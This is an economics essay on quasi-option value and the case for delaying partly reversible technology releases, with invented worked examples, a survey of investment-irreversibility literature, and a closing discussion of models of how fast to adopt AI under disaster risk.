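# Partial reversibility of technology release and the case for waiting

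## Why does uncertainty about harm give a reason to wait?

Postponing an irreversible choice lets a decision maker act on information that arrives later. In environmental economics, the value of being able to do so is called quasi-option value. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for motorways, dams and logging, where a project would destroy something whose worth nobody yet knew. The same reasoning applies to releasing a technology, which means making it available outside its developer's control or putting it into general use. A regulator who licenses a new pesticide may learn ten years later that it does serious harm, and by then farmers may have spread it over half a continent.

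In such a case, ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights each possible outcome by its probability and recommends release if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. It ignores the option of deciding later, when more is known. Quasi-option value accounts for that option, but the standard theory applies it to choices that nobody can undo, and few releases are completely irreversible. Suppliers can recall products, governments can outlaw and confiscate them, and engineers can find ways to reduce their effects, though these measures take resources and may fail. How strong the reason to wait remains in these partly reversible cases depends on how the argument works when a release is fully irreversible.

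### Land that can be developed only once

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) made this argument about wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) retells their example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. The authorities can preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, but they don't yet know what each option is worth. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, whereas logging it now removes the later choice. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an analyst should reduce the expected benefits of logging to account for the options it destroys.

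In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) started with the example of a ring motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. The proof holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who is indifferent between a gamble and receiving its average value for certain.

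*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual of cost-benefit analysis, gives numbers for a similar forest. Farming the land would bring a known return, while the standing forest could be worth a lot, perhaps because of genetic material in it, or rather little. If the owner preserves the forest for the first period and its value proves high, preserving it again brings a total of 320 over both periods, and converting it to farmland brings 140. If its value proves low, preserving it again brings 60 and converting it still brings 140. An owner who learns the value before deciding about the second period can therefore get 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. An owner who must decide in advance can either convert and get 140 in both cases, or preserve and get 320 or 60. Whichever the second owner chooses, the first does better in one case and no worse in the other.

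That is nearly all the mathematics there is. In the notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, slightly simplified, it comes to

E[max(preserve, develop)] ≥ max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E stands for the expected value and the two terms are the second-period benefits of each course. On the left the owner learns first and then takes the better course. On the right the owner takes the course that looks better on average. The gap between the two sides is the quasi-option value, and it cannot be negative, since an owner can always ignore the news. Land that the owner has already developed has no such gap, because the development stays in place whatever anyone finds out.

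The prospect of learning more can therefore change a decision to develop land into a decision to preserve it, but it cannot do the reverse. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, uses a decision tree to show that an owner who would preserve the land without expecting new information would also preserve it when expecting it.

Fisher later gave three conditions, quoted by Sunstein, for the extra value to exist: the future costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible. All three are necessary. Without uncertainty, there is nothing to learn. If the uncertainty can never be reduced, delay gains nothing, according to the OECD chapter. And Mäler points out that if the owner could undo the development at no cost, the prospect of better information would not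 affect the first decision, because the owner could develop now and restore the forest after learning that it was valuable.

The land model also assumes that what the planner learns does not depend on whether the development goes ahead, an assumption that Fisher and Hanemann (1989) call very important in *Option Value*. This is reasonable for wild land, since botanists discover a plant's uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption may fail for a technology whose harms appear only once people use it.

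The result holds when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount of land developed. If the planner can choose how much to develop and benefits follow some other curve, better information is not always a reason to develop less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. It can still fail if the decision maker is very unwilling to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another.

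### Irreversibility as a matter of cost

In a literal sense, every choice is irreversible because time runs one way. Sunstein gives the example that if an oil project in Alaska is delayed by five years, the oil it would have supplied in those years will not be available then. In another strict sense, hardly any physical change is irreversible, since people can, for example, replant forests. The OECD chapter notes that a secondary forest may look just like the primary forest it replaces, although its ecology differs. Sunstein therefore suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum, measured by what it would cost to restore the earlier state on a relevant timescale.

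Economists have formalized this idea. Following Jones and Ostroy, Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) ranks positions by their flexibility. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given outlay, it lets the decision maker move to a wider set of new positions. The fully irreversible choice in the 1974 papers is a special case, a position that no outlay can change. Ha-Duong's *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (1998) likewise treats perfect irreversibility as the limit of very low flexibility.

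A choice is irreversible to the degree that its effects are difficult or expensive to undo within the time that matters for the decision. A forest that will take three centuries to regrow is effectively lost to a planner concerned with the next fifty years, even if seedlings are cheap. Reversibility also depends on whether the effects last without support. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that some effects fade once people stop sustaining them, while others persist until somebody acts against them. A technology that users would soon abandon is therefore more reversible than one that spreads without further help, even if no authority could recall either.

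Irreversible losses can also lie on both sides of a decision. Ha-Duong describes the textbook case of a hydroelectric dam, where building would destroy a valley's ecosystem and use money that the builder cannot recover, so both losses favour waiting. In climate policy, the two kinds of loss favour different choices. Greenhouse gases accumulate for longer than a human generation, which favours early cuts in emissions, but the cuts need expensive equipment, and the money spent on it cannot be recovered if warming proves mild. Ha-Duong found that the environmental loss usually outweighed the financial one, with an option value of about half the opportunity cost of early cuts. A model by Kolstad, which Ha-Duong cites, produced the opposite result except when damage was catastrophic. The theory therefore does not favour restraint in general. The calculation has to include the loss from waiting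 as well as the loss from acting, and for a withheld technology, the loss from waiting begins with the benefits that people would have had in the meantime and cannot get back.

### What the value of waiting is made of

In *What's the Option?*, Christian Traeger (2013) turns this argument into a rule that adds to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In his two-period model, a decision maker first chooses whether to carry out an irreversible project. If they don't, they can choose again in the second period, after the uncertainty is resolved.

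Traeger values the decision not to go ahead in three ways, each crediting the decision maker with a little more foresight. In the crudest version the choice is now or never, so holding back means giving the project up for good. In the next version the decision maker can still go ahead in the second period but will know no more than before. In the last, the decision maker can go ahead later and will have learned the truth by then. Going ahead at once has the same value in all three versions, because it leaves no later choice to make. From these valuations come three quantities:

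- Net present value (NPV) = going ahead now − never going ahead
- Simple option value (SOV) = postponing without learning − never going ahead
- Quasi-option value (QOV) = postponing with learning − postponing without learning

The first is the figure that a conventional analysis reports, with a recommendation to proceed whenever it is positive. Simple option value is the value of being able to go ahead later even if nothing new is learned, and it arises because turning a project down today need not mean losing it. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has held back. Adding the last two gives the whole advantage of postponing over giving up. It is then best to go ahead now only if

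NPV > QOV + SOV

and to postpone if the inequality runs the other way. A positive net present value is not enough, and neither is one that merely exceeds the quasi-option value.

Discounting can outweigh the value of learning, because a postponed benefit is usually worth less. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. Let β be the present worth of one unit received in the second period. Postponing then has a simple option value of β and a quasi-option value of half of β, which together exceed the net present value of investing at once only if β is more than two thirds. A decision maker with a lower β invests at once, even though learning would have been worth something.

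### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and in arbitrary units. A developer has a new technology ready. It is harmful with probability p = 0.2 and otherwise harmless. Having it during the waiting period brings a benefit b = 5 in either case. Afterwards it brings a further benefit B = 50 if harmless and a loss L = 100 if harmful and left in place. The only drawback of waiting is losing b, and by the end of the wait everyone knows for certain whether the technology is harmful. Once the developer has released it, nobody can take it back.

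| Choice | If harmless (0.8) | If harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 + 50 = 55 | 5 − 100 = −95 | 25 |
| Wait, learn, release only if harmless | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 50 | −100 | 20 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 5 + 40 − 20 = 25, a positive net present value, so a conventional analysis would recommend release. Waiting is worth 40, because the developer keeps the whole expected benefit of the harmless case and avoids the harmful one, so it is worth 15 more than releasing now. Someone who waited and learned nothing would still release at the end and expect 20, which is the simple option value. Learning raises this to 40, and the additional 20 is the quasi-option value.

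Releasing now is worth 5 during the wait plus an expected 20 afterwards. That 20 is also the simple option value, so it appears on both sides of Traeger's inequality and cancels. This leaves the 5 that people gain during the wait against a quasi-option value of 20, so waiting is still better. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for business investment in its abstract: a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, this means comparing b with p × L, the expected loss that waiting avoids. B drops out because the eventual benefit of a harmless technology, however large, gives no reason to hurry if it will still be there after the wait.

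With these values of b and L, waiting is the better choice whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5 per cent. Under conventional analysis, release would remain the better choice until that probability reached about 37 per cent. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had in mind the cases between those two figures, where release looks better on average but is still a mistake. If the benefit during the wait were above 20 instead of 5, release would be better at the original probability. The advantage of waiting here comes entirely from learning, because if the wait taught nobody anything, release would be worth 25 and waiting only 20.

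Finance uses a different quantity, the option value defined by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It is the best result available to someone who can wait and learn, minus the best result available when the choice is now or never. In the example it is 40 − 25 = 15, the net gain from being able to postpone, whereas quasi-option value is the gain from learning for someone who has already postponed. Fisher argued that the two were equivalent, but Traeger explains that Mensink and Requate later showed they are not. The terms are still used inconsistently, and the OECD chapter calls the net figure "quasi-option value".

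Estimates for real cases are scarce and vary considerably. Fisher and Hanemann made a partly hypothetical estimate for a wild relative of maize from a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders hoped to use it to develop a perennial crop resistant to several virus diseases. They gave preservation of the habitat a one-in-four chance of yielding any benefit, and estimated its expected future benefit at $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for developing the land. Although development had a much larger expected future benefit, the option to learn was still worth $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore have left the land undeveloped unless the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by at least that much.

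The OECD chapter reports other estimates. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than correctly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits, such as those to the rest of the world. In a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to learn more first was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the clean-up. The chapter cites only one work on the release of a technology, Wesseler (2000), which suggested that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive quasi-option value. None of these figures carries over to another case, but they suggest that quasi-option value can be anything from a small correction to most of the total value.

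### Release, pause and ban

A developer can choose to hold a technology back. If a government imposes the wait, it matters whether the prohibition is a pause or a ban. A pause ends, or the authorities must renew it, at a stated date or on a stated condition, while a ban lasts until someone repeals it.

In the worked example, a pause that lasts until we know whether the technology is harmful is worth 40. A pause that expires before anyone learns anything is worth 20, which is less than immediate release. A ban that is never lifted is worth 0, because it rules out both the loss of 100 and the benefit of 50. The ban would also be worth 40 if the legislature reliably repealed it on learning that the technology was harmless, but if nobody acts, a pause expires and a ban stays in force.

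Quasi-option value is thus as much an argument against a permanent ban as against early release. The OECD chapter likewise finds that waiting is always better than committing to preserve its forest forever, as long as there is some chance that the forest will prove less valuable than the farmland. The argument is strongest when immediate release has a negative expected value. If the probability of harm in the example rises to 0.4, that value is −5. An analyst who considered only immediate release and a permanent ban would recommend the ban, which is worth 0, even though waiting to find out would be worth 30.

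## What changes when a release can be undone at a cost?

In the worked example, nobody could withdraw a harmful technology. We now assume that the developer can, by a recall or other means, at a reversal cost k. This cost covers everything spent or lost in undoing the release, including harm done before the reversal takes effect. We also assume at first that reversal always works and that the truth about the harm comes out on the same date whether or not the technology is in use.

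### The break-even reversal cost

When a released technology proves harmful, the developer can pay k to undo the release or leave it in place and suffer the loss L. The sensible course is whichever costs less, so releasing now is worth

b + (1 − p)B − p × min(k, L)

where min(k, L) is the smaller of the two amounts. Waiting is still worth (1 − p)B. That term appears in both values, so waiting is better only if the expected loss from releasing exceeds the benefit during the wait:

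p × min(k, L) > b

If reversal costs less than the harm it prevents, waiting is better when the reversal cost k exceeds b/p. With b = 5 and p = 0.2, the break-even reversal cost is 25.

| Reversal cost k | Release now | Wait | Better choice | Option to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40 | Release, by 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 43 | 40 | Release, by 3 | 18 |
| 25 | 40 | 40 | Equal | 15 |
| 40 | 37 | 40 | Wait, by 3 | 12 |
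| 100 or more | 25 | 40 | Wait, by 15 | 0 |

The last column gives the value of the option to reverse the release if it proves harmful. This value is p(L − k), the chance of needing reversal multiplied by the saving from it. At k = 10 the saving is 90 and the option is worth 18, which raises the value of release from 25 to 43. In finance this is a put option, a right to sell something at a set price, which protects the holder if that thing loses value.

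Release can be better than waiting even when reversal is costly. In the example, reversal can cost up to five times what people gain from having the technology during the wait, because the developer has only a one-in-five chance of needing it. The break-even cost rises as harm becomes less likely, reaching 50 at p = 0.1.

A developer should accept much more risk if a release can be undone at a cost of 10. Waiting is then better only when the probability of harm is above 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an irreversible release.

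### Where the value of learning goes

In Traeger's model, learning is useful only to a developer who has postponed. If a release can be reversed, learning is also useful after release. At k = 10, a developer who releases and learns nothing expects 25, while one who releases, learns the truth and can act on it expects 43. Learning is therefore worth 18 after release, compared with 20 after postponement.

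There are two ways to account for this. One keeps Traeger's definition, so quasi-option value stays at 20 however low the cost of reversal. The value of releasing then has to include the option to reverse. Under Traeger's rule, release is the better choice because that value, 43, exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value, 20 + 20 = 40.

The other convention defines quasi-option value as the value of learning if we wait minus its value if we release. This is 20 − 18 = 2, or p × k, and it falls to zero as reversal becomes free. The value of release stays at 25, the original figure without the option to reverse. Subtracting the simple option value of 20 leaves 5, the benefit during the wait, which exceeds the quasi-option value of 2 by 3. The recommendation is again to release, by the same margin.

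An analyst who mixes the conventions can make the wrong choice. When k = 40, waiting is better by 3. Releasing is worth 37 with the option to reverse included, and quasi-option value is 8 on the narrower definition. Someone who compares 37 with 20 + 8 = 28 counts the option to reverse twice and will release when they should wait.

Messina and Bosetti (2003), in *Uncertainty and Option Value in Land Allocation Problems*, give another definition of "quasi-option value": the net gain from being able to postpone, which was 15 in the worked example when release was irreversible. If the ability to reverse a release is counted as part of the flexibility, the value is 18 when reversal costs 10. This measure rises as the reversal cost falls, even though the reason to wait is disappearing, because it includes the value of flexibility after release. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option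 value* had already distinguished the option value of postponing from the value of information in the decision as a whole. For one technology with one reversal cost, an analyst could therefore report a quasi-option value of 20, 2 or 18 depending on the definition, and a large figure is an argument for waiting under only some of these definitions.

### A firm that can sell its machines

Economists have worked out partial reversal most fully for business investment. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) models a firm that buys machines before it knows how profitable they will be. In a second period, the firm learns the state of its market and can then sell machines at a resale price or buy more at a new purchase price. Reversal is costly if the resale price is below the original purchase price, and later expansion is costly if the new purchase price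 is above it.

In the second period, the firm sells machines if its last one would earn less than the resale price, and it stops when the last one left earns as much as it would sell for. If its last machine would earn more than the purchase price, the firm buys until the last one earns no more than a new one costs. If the last machine would earn an amount between the two prices, the firm neither buys nor sells.

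An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the decision to buy today. A machine costs 100. In the second period, the firm can sell it for 60 or buy another for 130. If the firm keeps the machine, it would earn 20, 100 or 180 over its remaining life, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The example ignores first-period earnings and discounting. The machine would earn 100 on average, so a manager who assumes the firm will always keep it expects to break even.

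That manager has overlooked two options. If the machine would earn only 20, the firm can sell it for 60 and be 40 better off. This happens a quarter of the time, so buying the machine brings a put option worth 10. If a machine would earn 180, a firm that had held back could still buy one for 130 and gain 50. Buying today uses up that chance, a call option worth 12.5. In general,

value of a machine bought today = expected earnings if kept + put option − call option

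and here the sum is 97.5, so the firm should not buy at 100.

If the resale price rises from 60 to 80, the put option is worth 15 instead of 10, the machine is worth 102.5, and the firm buys. Raising the future purchase price from 130 to 150 instead has the same effect, because it reduces the value of the call option from 12.5 to 7.5. Abel and colleagues prove that, in general, easier reversal encourages investment today, while easier expansion later discourages it. A one-unit increase in the resale price raises the value of a machine by the discounted probability that the firm will sell it, just as a one-unit reduction in k raises the value of release by p in the worked example.

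Irreversibility alone does not discourage investment. A firm that can neither sell machines later nor buy more should follow the conventional rule, because it has neither option. The firm should demand more than the conventional return if it cannot sell but can buy later, and accept less if it can sell but cannot buy later. When both are possible, the answer depends on which option is worth more. Dixit and Pindyck (1997) explain in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* that the ability to expand later creates the call option, and irreversibility only removes the put option that would have offset it.

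For a technology, the call option is the chance to release later. The break-even reversal cost is 25 only if this chance loses no value during the wait. Suppose that a harmless technology released after the wait would bring 40 instead of 50, perhaps because a rival has taken part of the market. Waiting is then worth 32, and the break-even reversal cost rises to 65. If waiting meant losing the opportunity altogether, it would be worth nothing, and the developer should release the technology even if the release were irreversible, because its expected value would be 25. The reversibility of a release therefore matters less than usual when the decision to withhold is also hard to reverse.

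In one calculation by Dixit and Pindyck, a firm pays 3 for a unit of capital that it could resell for 1, in a volatile market. If both prices stay fixed, the firm should invest once an index of demand reaches 6.59. If the resale price instead falls at 20 per cent a year, making the investment less reversible over time, the threshold rises only to 6.72. A firm that waits for demand that strong is unlikely to want to sell for a long time, so the resale terms hardly affect its choice today. By contrast, if the purchase price rises at 20 per cent a year and the resale price stays fixed, the threshold falls to 3.07.

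This finding does not carry over to every technology. A firm that sells a machine recovers at most its resale price, whereas a harmful technology can do damage many times larger than its benefits. If the harm is large enough, the option to reverse can be valuable even when the harm is unlikely. For example, if the probability of harm were only 0.002 but the loss were 10,000, an option to reverse at a cost of 10 would be worth about 20, as much as free reversal is worth in the table.

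### News that no longer matters

The firm's options also change which uncertainties it should care about. In the invented example, if the machine's worst outcome falls from 20 to 0, average earnings drop by 5, but the value of the machine stays at 97.5 because the firm would sell it for 60 in either case. A better best outcome makes no difference either, since the firm would buy more machines anyway. Only news in the middle range, where the firm would keep what it has, affects the incentive to invest. Abel and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks principle".

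By contrast, Bernanke's "bad-news principle" applies to investment that the firm cannot reverse but can freely expand. Nothing limits the firm's losses in that case, so the full range of bad outcomes counts against investing.

A released technology moves from Bernanke's case towards the Goldilocks case as reversal becomes possible. In the worked example, if reversal is certain to work and its cost, k, is below the harm left in place, L, then the size of L doesn't affect the decision. With k = 10, releasing is worth 43 whether L is 100 or 10,000. A developer with a perfectly reliable recall could therefore ignore how bad the worst outcomes were and consider only the likelihood and cost of a recall.

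### Small costs and reluctant reversal

In the worked example, the value of release falls steadily as the reversal cost k rises, so a small cost has a small effect, because the developer releases once, learns the truth once and reverses at most once. A firm in a fluctuating market faces a harder problem because it may reverse repeatedly. If it sells capacity in a slump, it may want to buy it back two years later, and it loses the gap between the purchase and resale prices on each round trip.

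Even a small cost of reversal has a large effect on when a firm should act. A firm should buy capital when its return rises above one threshold and sell it when the return falls below another. The 1995 working-paper version of Abel and Eberly's *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) shows that even when the gap between purchase and resale prices is small, these thresholds are closer to those for complete irreversibility than to those for free reversal. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1989) has a similar result for firms that enter and leave a market. An idle firm stays out until prices are well above its costs, and an active one stays in until they are well below. The gap between the two trigger prices is considerable even if entering and leaving cost little.

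Baley and Blanco (2025), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, find the same sensitivity in data from Chilean manufacturers. They estimate a 12 per cent gap between the purchase and resale prices of capital. In their model, a 1 per cent change in productivity across the economy leads to a total deviation of about 2 per cent in firms' ratio of capital to productivity before they have adjusted, compared with about 1 per cent without the price gap. A gap of this size therefore roughly doubles the persistence of the disturbance.

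The evidence about a technology's harm determines which of these cases applies. A single decisive finding, such as proof that a drug causes birth defects, fits the worked example. When the evidence points one way and then the other, a regulator is in the firm's position and has a reason to delay the reversal as well as the release.

Suppose the developer has already released the technology and a worrying study puts the chance of harm at one half. Reversing now would cost 10 and forgo the later benefit of 50. Leaving the technology in place for good would bring 50 or −100 with equal chances, an average of −25. The developer could also keep it in use for one more year, which would add 5 in harm if it is harmful, and then decide on conclusive evidence. That brings 50 in the harmless case and −15 in the harmful one, an average of 17.5, which is far better than the −10 from reversing at once.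 The delay is reasonable, but it raises the cost of reversal in the harmful case from 10 to 15, so an estimate of k that assumes prompt action at the first warning is likely to be too low.

Abel and Eberly's *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* examines two opposing effects of costly reversal on how much capital firms hold in the long run. Firms buy less because they fear being stuck with it, but they also keep capital they would like to sell. Their average stock can end up higher or lower than if they could reverse freely. Similarly, making technology releases harder to undo would not necessarily reduce the number of harmful technologies in use, because careful developers would release fewer technologies but a larger share of the harmful ones would stay in use.

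### Reversal that fails or comes late

Recalls miss some items, and bans meet evasion. Let s be the probability that an attempt to undo the release stops the harm, and suppose that the attempt costs k whether or not it succeeds. The loss in the harmful case is then

k + (1 − s)L

If reversal can fail, it is worth attempting only when the chance of success s times the loss L exceeds the cost k of the attempt. The value of the option to reverse then falls from p(L − k) to p(sL − k). With k = 10 and an even chance of success, the expected loss in the harmful case is 60 and releasing is worth 33, which is 7 less than waiting. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected loss is 20 and releasing is worth 41, which is 1 more than waiting.

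The break-even rule still applies, with the whole expression in place of k. Release is better only if the loss is below b/p, which is 25 in the example. If an attempt to undo the release costs 10, the expected residual harm must be below 15. This means s must exceed 85 per cent when L is 100, 98.5 per cent when L is 1,000, and 99.85 per cent when L is 10,000.

Because reversal can fail, the decision again depends on the extreme outcomes that guaranteed reversal would rule out. A recall that works 99 times in 100 is almost as good as one that always works when the harm left in place is a loss of 100. When that loss is 10,000, the less reliable recall adds 100 to the expected loss in the harmful case and makes release a serious mistake. It is also hard to know whether a recall method is reliable enough. A success rate of 99.85 per cent means about one failure in 667 attempts, and few technologies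 have a record of hundreds of comparable withdrawals from which to estimate such a rate.

Repeating a failed recall helps if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. A recall that works half the time, at 10 per attempt, costs 20 on average if the developer can repeat it until it succeeds and little harm is done between attempts. That is below the break-even cost, although a single attempt with the same success rate was not good enough. Repetition doesn't help if the same obstacle blocks every attempt, such as a pest that has become established in the wild.

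Sometimes a decision maker can learn how well reversal works only by paying for it. Messina and Bosetti model this for partly degraded land that its owner can leave alone, develop or restore as a natural park. Restoration requires an initial investment, and its quality may prove low, medium or high, depending on features of the site that nobody knows fully until the work is under way. A planner who assumed average quality would be right on average, but could not promise that this particular site would recover.

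A small chance of failure matters even more directly if the scale of a release is adjustable. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) studies policies whose level the authorities can set high or low. Any chance that irreversibility will prevent a later adjustment they want changes the best initial level. They should start lower if they might be unable to lower the level later, and higher if they might be unable to raise it. In the all-or-nothing worked example, by contrast, the risk of failure changes the decision only once it crosses the threshold. A developer who can choose any number of users between ten and ten million should respond even to small risks of failure by starting with fewer users.

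Delay in withdrawing a technology raises the reversal cost, k. Suppose that a harmful technology does damage worth 5 a year until it is fully withdrawn, which takes three years. The reversal cost then rises from 10 to 25, the break-even figure, and the advantage of releasing disappears. If the annual harm started at 5 and doubled each year, k would reach 25 in two years.

Delay also raises the success rate needed for release to be better than waiting. With L at 100 and no delay, the rate must exceed 85 per cent. With damage of 5 a year, it must exceed 90 per cent after one year and 95 per cent after two. After three years, even certain success makes release only as good as waiting. These figures assume that a failed attempt adds the full 100 to the damage already done. If L includes some of that early damage, the required rate is somewhat lower.

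Whoever can reverse a release may also have too little reason to do so. The firm in Abel and colleagues' model owns its machines and suffers the loss if it keeps bad ones. But a developer who would pay the reversal cost of 10 and bear only 5 of the harm of 100 would leave the technology in place. The option to reverse is then worth nothing to the public, even though reversal would certainly work and would cost much less than the harm.

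### Reversal that fails when it is most needed

Abel and colleagues explain why an asset with many potential buyers can still be difficult to sell. They say investment is at least partly irreversible if the shocks that make an owner want to sell hit everyone who could use the asset. For example, when a steel company wants to sell a mill because the steel market is depressed, no other steel company will pay anything near the price of a new one. The company's office furniture keeps its resale value because firms in other industries can use it.

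*Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) documents this kind of sale, following the equipment of three large aerospace plants in southern California that wound down in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War cut defence orders. The equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Machine tools, which usually have a good second-hand market, sold for less than 40 cents. One giant machine for moving sections of fuselage and wing to a cutting tool had cost $5 million. It sold for $2,500 at auction, according to a press report cited in the paper. Other aerospace firms paid more than outsiders because they could use the equipment's special features, but the whole industry was shrinking. Winding down the plants and selling the equipment took several years.

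These losses are far above the 12 per cent that Baley and Blanco estimate for manufacturers in general. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different countries and methods, but it fits what the steel mill example would lead one to expect. Some resale values were even negative. Owners of old plants often demolished the buildings, since removing asbestos and meeting other environmental standards would have cost more than a buyer would pay. In Dixit and Pindyck's model, too, the amount a firm receives for capital can fall as it installs more, and can drop below zero if the firm has to restore the land.

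A condition like the one for steel mills applies to released technologies. Reversal is least dependable when whatever makes the harm severe also makes it harder to undo. The most direct case is an organism that spreads by itself, because the further it spreads, the more damage it does and the more places there are to clear. Heavy use can have the same effect, since a product that millions of people depend on can injure more of them and is harder to withdraw. But if a harm comes from one faulty batch, its severity may depend on the dose and be unrelated to how easily the manufacturer can trace the boxes. Reversal should then work about as well in severe cases as in mild ones.

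The difference can change the decision even if the average success rate stays the same. Suppose the probability of harm is still 0.2, but harm can be mild or severe. Mild harm has a probability of 0.15 and causes a loss of 50, while severe harm has a probability of 0.05 and causes a loss of 250, so the average loss in a harmful case is still 100. Attempting reversal costs 10 and succeeds in 90 per cent of harmful cases overall.

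| | Success if harm is mild | Success if harm is severe | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success unrelated to severity | 90% | 90% | 41 | 40 |
| Success lower when harm is severe | 100% | 60% | 38 | 40 |

If the chance of reversing a release doesn't depend on how severe the harm is, the expected loss from releasing is 4, with 2 from the cost of attempts and 2 from the harm that remains when they fail. This is less than the 5 that people would miss out on by waiting, so release is better. If reversal always works against mild harm but only 60 per cent of the time against severe harm, the attempts still cost 2 on average, but the expected remaining harm rises to 5. The expected loss is then 7, which is more than 5, so waiting is better.

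Multiplying the average loss by the average failure rate would give the first row in both cases. Most recorded withdrawals may involve products that did limited damage, and a high success rate among them would be poor evidence about a technology whose worst harms are also the hardest to stop.

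## Does waiting reveal the harm, or only use?

In the worked example, everyone knows by the end of the wait whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody has used it. This is learning without use, where time, research or testing reveals the harm while the developer holds the technology back. Toxicologists, for example, can find out that a pesticide kills bees before any farmer sprays it. Other harms become known only once people use a technology, which is called learning by use. For example, a laboratory can't reproduce what happens to a school system when every pupil has software that writes essays.

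If only use reveals the harm, the developer in the worked example learns nothing by waiting, and even an irreversible release is better than waiting. The effect is larger if the probability of harm is 0.4 and reversal costs 10. Releasing is then worth 31, and waiting is worth nearly as much, 30, if research would reveal the truth during the wait. If only use would reveal it, waiting is worth nothing, because the developer, having learned nothing, would expect to lose 10 by releasing at the end and so would never release.

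The early work on wild land assumed that people could learn without using the land. Two recent models address how fast society should adopt artificial intelligence when it may prove harmful. They differ mainly in how people discover the harm, and this leads to different recommendations.

### When time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector that has switched is stuck with the new technology with probability η and otherwise goes back to the old one at no cost. The reversal success probability s therefore corresponds to 1 − η.

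Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, at a speed that does not depend on how many sectors have switched to the new technology. A disaster that is coming could arrive in any year, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. They make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

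If the technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_O and Q_N are a sector's yearly output under the old and new technology, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The planner's current belief that a disaster is coming is μ, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive. The discount rate is ρ, and δ is the sector's damage after a disaster as a multiple of its output under the new technology.

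The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. The right side is this year's expected loss from a disaster. It is the product of the chance that the disaster strikes, μλ, the chance that the sector is stuck, η, and the present value of what a stuck sector loses. That loss consists of the old technology's output, which the sector can no longer get, and the damage in excess of the new technology's own output. If η were zero, the right side would be zero and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better.

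In the numerical example, the planner starts with a 20 per cent belief that a disaster is coming, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, the best path takes almost 60.

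Surprisingly, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows in step with the technology's capabilities, since a system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. The damage in a sector that cannot stop using the technology therefore grows every year. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Fast growth also means that a short delay loses a smaller share of the technology's benefits, because more of them lie far in the future.

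The effect takes time to appear. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at year 20, with about 5 per cent of sectors against 3 per cent for the slower-growing one, because it becomes much better than the old technology sooner. By year 30 it is well behind, with about 14 per cent against 29. The result also depends on damage growing with capability. They show in their online appendix that if damage is a fixed amount, faster growth speeds up the best adoption path. Faster growth also favours adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

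Changing η shows the effect of partial reversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman report only the case η = 1/2. The other rows below are calculated from their formula for the slower-growing technology, keeping everything else as in their example and assuming that no disaster has struck.

| Chance of being stuck (η) | First sectors switch | Share of sectors at year 20 | All sectors have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
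| 1 | Year 25 | 0% | Year 53 |
| 0.5 | Year 18 | 3% | Year 43 |
| 0.25 | Year 12 | 22% | Year 34 |
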